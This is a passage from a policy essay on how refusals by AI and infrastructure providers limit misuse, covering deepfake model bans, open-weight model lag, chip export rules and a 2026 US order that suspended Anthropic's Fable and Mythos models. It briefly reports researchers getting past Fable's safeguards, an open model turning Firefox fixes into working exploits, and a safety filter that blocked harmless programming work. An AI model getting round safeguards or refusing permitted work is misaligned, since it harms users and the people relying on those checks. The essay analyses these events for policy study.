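Early in 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable models designed to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The site banned such models in May. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai was itself a customer that payment processors might refuse, and it responded by restricting its users.

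Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But it had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save copies, much as Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. The users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a larger and more general site, under names that hid their purpose. That is about a tenth of the number deleted, though people probably saved the most popular models first. Hugging Face took nearly five months to remove some of the uploads, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

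Later studies found that many deleted models were still available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the sexual models that people shared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and found that nearly all the links led to one archive site. Of the models shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. This does not mean that 63% of deleted models survive, because people share only links that work.

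Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied a wider sample of 23,947 models advertised for uses that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts, and found that 12% were still available through an archive after their original platform banned them. They also recorded a sudden mass move from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules. But only 935 of the models were for depicting real people, and many of the others produced sexual content or copied protected characters, so the 12% is weak evidence about deepfakes in particular.

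There is less evidence about people's behaviour. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users shared more models and guides in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. The paper calls this brief rise possible displacement. Nobody has measured how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban, so if casual users gave up when the models disappeared from Civitai, none of these studies would show it.

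### After MrDeepFakes closed

The closure of MrDeepFakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, provides the closest thing to a measurement of displacement. The site shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent.

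Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums over 48 weeks. For each forum, they estimated how active the deepfake section would have been without the two events, using a combination of other pornography sections whose combined activity had closely tracked it beforehand. On all three forums, activity stayed at or above the estimate. People posted and requested more deepfakes, and in some cases new contributors arrived.

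This is strong evidence that the closure and the new law did not cause a lasting fall in activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that users of MrDeepFakes moved there. On one forum the increase began before either event. Improving AI tools would also have increased deepfakes but not the other kinds of pornography in the comparison. And the researchers did not subtract the activity that ended with MrDeepFakes, so total activity could have fallen even though it rose elsewhere. However, MrDeepFakes was smaller than either of the two specialised forums in the study, so they could have absorbed its users fairly easily.

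In the formula, the service provider's refusal had an e of 1 for the site, which closed for good. For the site's users, s seems to have been high, because other forums already offered much the same thing.

### How many months open-weight models lag

Deepfake makers can use image models that are several years old. A hacker or an AI agent's operator may need a model close to the frontier, so the value of refusing them depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

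On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability to measure how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many tests, and Mozilla used data on how long a task AI agents can complete. *How far behind are open models* separated tests with public questions from those with mostly secret ones. For hacking, AISI ran 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported results from a separate index in October.

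| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | Best available | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Nine public tests | Best available | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
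| Eight private tests | Best available | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | AISI |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones, probably because some developers train their models to do well on public tests. Part of the difference may be measurement error, since private testers often use outside hosts that may run open-weight models badly. Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months but warns that this may be too low, partly because closed developers do not always release their best models. Its estimate would rise to six months if an open-weight model had to outscore the closed one rather than come statistically close. A lag of three to ten months seems a reasonable estimate for 2026, and distillation may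 be one reason it is not longer.

The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

### How the lag limits the value of refusal

When a provider of closed models refuses a customer, it can keep that customer from a harmful task only until an open-weight model is good enough for it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on AISI's short hacking tasks. A hacker who needed that level of skill and lost access to every closed model in April would have had to wait about two months. A scammer who wants a friendly message translated would not have to wait at all, because older open-weight models can already translate it.

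This is an upper limit because the customer may find another closed provider, a reseller or a stolen key first. The limit applies only to tasks that need a fixed level of ability. Someone who needs to be ahead of others, such as a company competing with OpenAI or a spy agency attacking well-defended networks, is still at a disadvantage after L months because closed models have improved in the meantime. Refusal can keep affecting that customer for as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

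The limit also applies to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. The value of those restrictions depends on how much defenders can patch before attackers catch up. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If it had caught up as quickly in hacking, restricting the Mythos model of the same generation would have given defenders about two months. The measured lags in hacking are longer, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April.

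Attackers may not need to match Mythos to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A closed provider's refusal would not have stopped this, though Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users.

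### Hardware, convenience and hosts

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good gaming card holds. Most scammers do not own such equipment or know how to set it up. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. For someone who has to run a model at home, the longest delay a refusal can cause may therefore be closer to a year than to six months.

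Most people can avoid the hardware problem by renting access from a host. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. A customer who pays those prices is using the developer's service, so the developer can monitor the account and close it. An independent host can do the same with its own customers. If every host refused a customer, lack of hardware would become a serious obstacle.

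However, a customer refused by other hosts needs only one willing host, as with the DNA suppliers. Wang and colleagues found two companies that sold access to 3,930 of the models in their sample. Some hosts also promise not to store customers' data, which makes misuse harder to investigate.

Many offenders use whatever is easiest and never look for a host. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 services offering fake nudes drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. They argue that small obstacles can therefore prevent a good deal of abuse, especially because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare deepfakes with film and music piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined pirates could still find them. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect,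 because a non-consensual deepfake has no legal version that people could buy instead.

The results from the three forums do not contradict this argument, because people who post on a specialised forum are more committed than a teenager who tries an app once. For the teenager, s may be well below 1 even though a substitute exists. That depends largely on whether the large platforms keep the easy tools out of sight. In July 2026 the group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

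Open-weight models also give legitimate customers a substitute when a closed provider wrongly refuses them. A researcher in an excluded country can run one without buying from a dubious reseller, and a hospital without access to Mythos can use one to check its own software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in the article thinks such benefits are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The hospital may still be better off with the model, but only if someone there knows how to use it.

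## Refusals made jointly or required by law

Refusal often fails because the customer needs only one willing supplier, such as a host for an open-weight model or a firm that makes DNA. Suppose each supplier turns a bad customer away 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the customer tries them all. The table shows the customer's chance of finding a willing supplier (s in the formula) and how it changes if a common rule raises each supplier's refusal rate to 99%.

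| Number of suppliers | Each refuses 90% of the time | Each refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 38 | 98% | 32% |

A common rule can therefore make a large difference, but s goes back to 1 if a single supplier outside the rule accepts every customer. Companies can try to agree on such a rule themselves, or a government can impose one.

### What AI companies tell each other

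OpenAI and Anthropic already share indicators of abuse with other companies, but each company decides for itself whom to ban. In April 2026 the White House offered to help companies fight distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the heads of federal agencies in a memo that the administration would share intelligence about distillation campaigns, including their tactics, with American AI companies. The administration also promised to help companies coordinate their defences and to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

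In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called these steps reasonable but thought they would not stop Chinese developers because they have too much to gain. He also noted that the memo left out export controls on chips, perhaps because President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. Uren's doubts look justified so far, since Alibaba's campaign against Claude was under way the following month.

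A shared list of banned users would go further than shared indicators, because a company could refuse someone who had never misused its own product. OpenAI has moved in this direction with the services that resell its models, since a user banned by one should not be able to join another. But a shared list would have the same gaps as the identity checks it relies on.

### Antitrust law and the wrongly accused

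American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse certain customers is more likely to be illegal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court considered an agreement among dress manufacturers not to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs, which the manufacturers called piracy. The Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if every state had outlawed the copying. AI developers that agreed to refuse distillers would be in a similar position, because they too would be acting together against companies that copy their products and compete with them.

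The law has since become less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to treat a joint refusal as automatically illegal where the group lacked market power and did not control something its competitors needed. The few companies with the strongest models might well fail that test. A shared list of romance scammers would be much easier to defend, because the scammers don't compete with OpenAI.

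The safest course is for companies to share facts and then decide separately. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The White House memo encouraging coordination probably makes a federal case less likely, but it cannot change the law, and a company that lost access could still sue for triple damages.

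The other difficulty is due process. In the earlier screening example, a provider flagged 90 malicious customers and 9,999 innocent ones. Banning them all averted 1,512 units of harm when each malicious customer had a 90% chance of finding a good substitute. If the other major providers copied the list and that chance fell to 30%, the bans would avert 4,104 units, about 2.7 times as much. But the innocent customers would lose their substitutes too. A programmer who would only be inconvenienced by losing one chatbot out of four could lose a job after losing all four, so the harm to innocent people could easily grow by more than 2.7 times.

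A shared list therefore needs better evidence for each name than an ordinary ban does, and someone independent to hear appeals. A company that copied a name from the list could not judge an appeal well because it has not seen the conversations that led to the ban.

### When infrastructure firms dropped Kiwi Farms

The best measurement of what happens when many suppliers refuse a customer at once comes from outside AI. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns, particularly against transgender and autistic people, and some targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist by falsely reporting that she had committed murders. She started a campaign to get technology companies to stop serving the forum.

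Cloudflare had protected the site for years from attacks that flood it with traffic. It first argued that it should not police content without a court order, then ended its service on 3 September, citing an "immediate threat to human life". A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, took over and withdrew two days later. DiamWall, a third protection firm, stopped protecting the site on 15 September, and in October several large network operators began to block traffic to the forum.

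Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured the effects by comparing the forum's daily activity before and after 3 September. They had collected its entire public history, about 10 million posts by 59,000 users. They also tracked the forum's Telegram channels, estimated visits to its web addresses, and its largest rival.

| Date in 2022 | Activity on the forum |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Falls by about 20% after Cloudflare leaves |
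| 18 September | Falls to zero for about a week |
| 27 September | The forum returns |
| 23 October | Falls to zero for another week |
| 30 October | The forum returns again and stays mostly stable |
| End of December | Posts, active users and visits are about half their earlier level |

The forum was permanently back online eight weeks after Cloudflare stopped serving it, though it was much smaller. Many members talked on Telegram while it was down but returned when it reopened, and few seem to have moved to the rival forum. The activist's supporters lost interest within weeks, while the forum's owner kept working on the site and eventually hosted it through his own company.

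The refusals drove away about 87% of the casual users but only half of the core members, who made up 9% of users and had written 80% of the posts. The publicity also attracted nearly 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were briefly more than twice as toxic as before. The forum regained its old level of activity later in 2023, before further disruption pushed it mainly onto the dark web.

Halving a harassment forum's activity may do a lot of good, but Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment and could not say whether victims suffered less. If the core members did most of the harassing, the benefit was much smaller than the fall in visits suggests.

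The firms that still served the forum came under increasing pressure as others left. Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It then postponed the decision, partly because only one other authority issued certificates of that type. A mistaken refusal does little harm to a customer who has many other companies to choose from, but the last company to refuse decides whether the customer can operate at all.

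### Why an AI customer is different from a forum

Kiwi Farms' operators could restore the site from a backup on almost any server. A hacker who loses access to Claude cannot rebuild it, and very few companies sell anything as good. In this respect, a joint refusal should work better in AI, at least until an open-weight model is as good.

In other respects, refusal should work less well against scammers who use chatbots than it did against Kiwi Farms. Kiwi Farms had to operate in public, so campaigners could see where it had moved and complain to its new supplier. A scammer can open another account privately, and the new provider may not know about the ban. The forum also lost members because a community is less attractive when half the people have left, whereas a scammer does not need other scammers to use the same chatbot.

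The firms also refused Kiwi Farms one after another, under public pressure, which gave its owner time to look for replacements. A simultaneous refusal might have done more damage, but the firms would have had to plan it together, and antitrust law discourages that.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A government can require measures that competitors may not lawfully agree on among themselves. In January 2024, the year after Egan and Heim made their proposal for cloud hosts, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that partly resembled it. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and it appears never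 to have taken effect.

KYC duties returned through chip export controls. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that required cloud providers, in some cases, to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

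In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased the sale of certain chips to Chinese commercial buyers. It required the buyers to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. Licence applicants also had to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

These duties are narrower than Egan and Heim's original proposal, in which the amount of computing would trigger a check, whoever owned the chips. The export rules require a check only when a licence is needed, so an American host that buys its chips at home can avoid the requirement altogether. The rules also do little about a customer who rents a modest amount of computing to run an open-weight model for fraud.

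### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even if the subsidiary is outside China, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia that someone else owned.

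A rule published on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect that day and requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters also now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some buyers with an American parent. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay before the rule applies, so data centres may have some time to adjust.

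BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

It is too early to measure any effect, but Chinese developers evidently expect one. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. DeepSeek's experience makes that plausible. According to Uren, DeepSeek delayed its V4 model considerably after trying to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's.

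Chinese companies are unlikely to lose access completely, though. Just Security describes them adapting to each new restriction by smuggling chips, using front companies and carrying data to computing centres in Southeast Asia. Some blacklisted companies set up new subsidiaries within weeks. The November rule closes one of these routes and will probably increase use of the others.

If the rule does slow Moonshot, it could make other refusals more effective. Moonshot publishes the weights of its strongest models, so if it released them later, a hacker refused by other developers would wait longer for an open-weight substitute. Researchers and hospitals that American companies will not serve would also wait longer. Data centres in the five added countries will need licences even if none of their customers is Chinese.

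### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved customers on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone.

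Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had begun asking some users for passports in April, but most users had never shown one. A provider that had to exclude foreigners continuously would need to establish the nationality of every user, including Americans, so a rule like this could make occasional identity checks universal.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
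| 9 June | On general sale | Approved customers only |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Some American organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | General access returns | Access returns, with some partners still waiting |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

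### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a named company to get a licence. Lawfare explains that this avoids the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the department had already sent Nvidia such letters about its chips.

The letter cited the power to impose temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the power to control goods or technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. Lawfare considered the legal basis at least plausible, and stronger than the basis for the government's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

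Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two weaknesses. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The November chip rule probably has a firmer basis, because it controls a physical product according to how a data centre will use it.

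The order also went far beyond the stated danger of Chinese spying. The military intelligence power concerns particular countries, as the Harvard Law Review points out, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, so even a Canadian accountant lost access.

No court decided these questions. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The company dropped the case once access returned. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

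### What the withdrawal achieved

Most of the published evidence about the benefit comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing there was none. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

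Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown the report by Anthropic, agreed that the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If these accounts are correct, s and q were both about 1 for the reported technique, and the withdrawal averted almost no harm from it. The order could still have been useful if someone was close to finding a broader way past the safeguards and needed those weeks to find it. Lutnick described a risk of this kind of misuse rather than a known case.

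The order did lead to the new filter on Fable. Anthropic says government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that Fable can still find the flaws, because the filter only recognises the request and sends it to an older model. Anthropic admits the filter also blocked harmless programming work more often. Anthropic could presumably have built the same filter without withdrawing the models from everyone, though perhaps not as quickly.

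Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. This may be the order's most valuable result, because testers can then find weaknesses before anybody depends on the model. The order's critics worry about it most, because they see it as the beginning of government control over releases.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but the government lifted the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which officials had said they wanted.

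### Should the law decide who gets access?

The main argument for legal duties is that they protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Without them, a company that demands documents or turns away a doubtful customer loses the sale to a supplier that asks no questions. Google faced this problem when other firms sought to take over Project Maven. If every supplier has to make the same checks, none gains by skipping them, provided that the government inspects suppliers and punishes violations. The record of know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking suggests that a rule alone will not be enough.

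Legal duties can also be fairer to the customer. A statute can specify the grounds for refusal, require notice and allow an appeal to a court, none of which a private company has to offer. Cloudflare similarly argued that a legal process would have been the right way to deal with Kiwi Farms, although it acted alone because the authorities were too slow.

The June order had few of these advantages. It applied to one company, gave no notice and came after the product had gone on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and noted that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. That doubt is hard to dismiss, because the administration was already fighting the company in court.

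The process that followed was little more transparent. An executive order of 2 June had promised a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Yet on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to sell it widely. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company could treat such a request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

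The Center, which is close to the Democratic Party, warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. This is hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But any government that can secretly decide who may use the best models will be tempted to favour its friends, and the public would have trouble finding out. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

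Such a law would still not bind foreign suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American restrictions on releases could help Chinese companies win customers abroad. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout June, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it whatever Lutnick ordered. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is something physical to track. That seems too strong for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, but the argument is better for models that people can download.

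Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones, so an American rule can apply to a data centre in Singapore. But a country that makes its own chips can eventually ignore the rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore proposes an international system to track chips and their users, modelled on the treaties that limit nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States and China would both have to join, which may be difficult because in 2026 they could not agree on whether distillation was theft.
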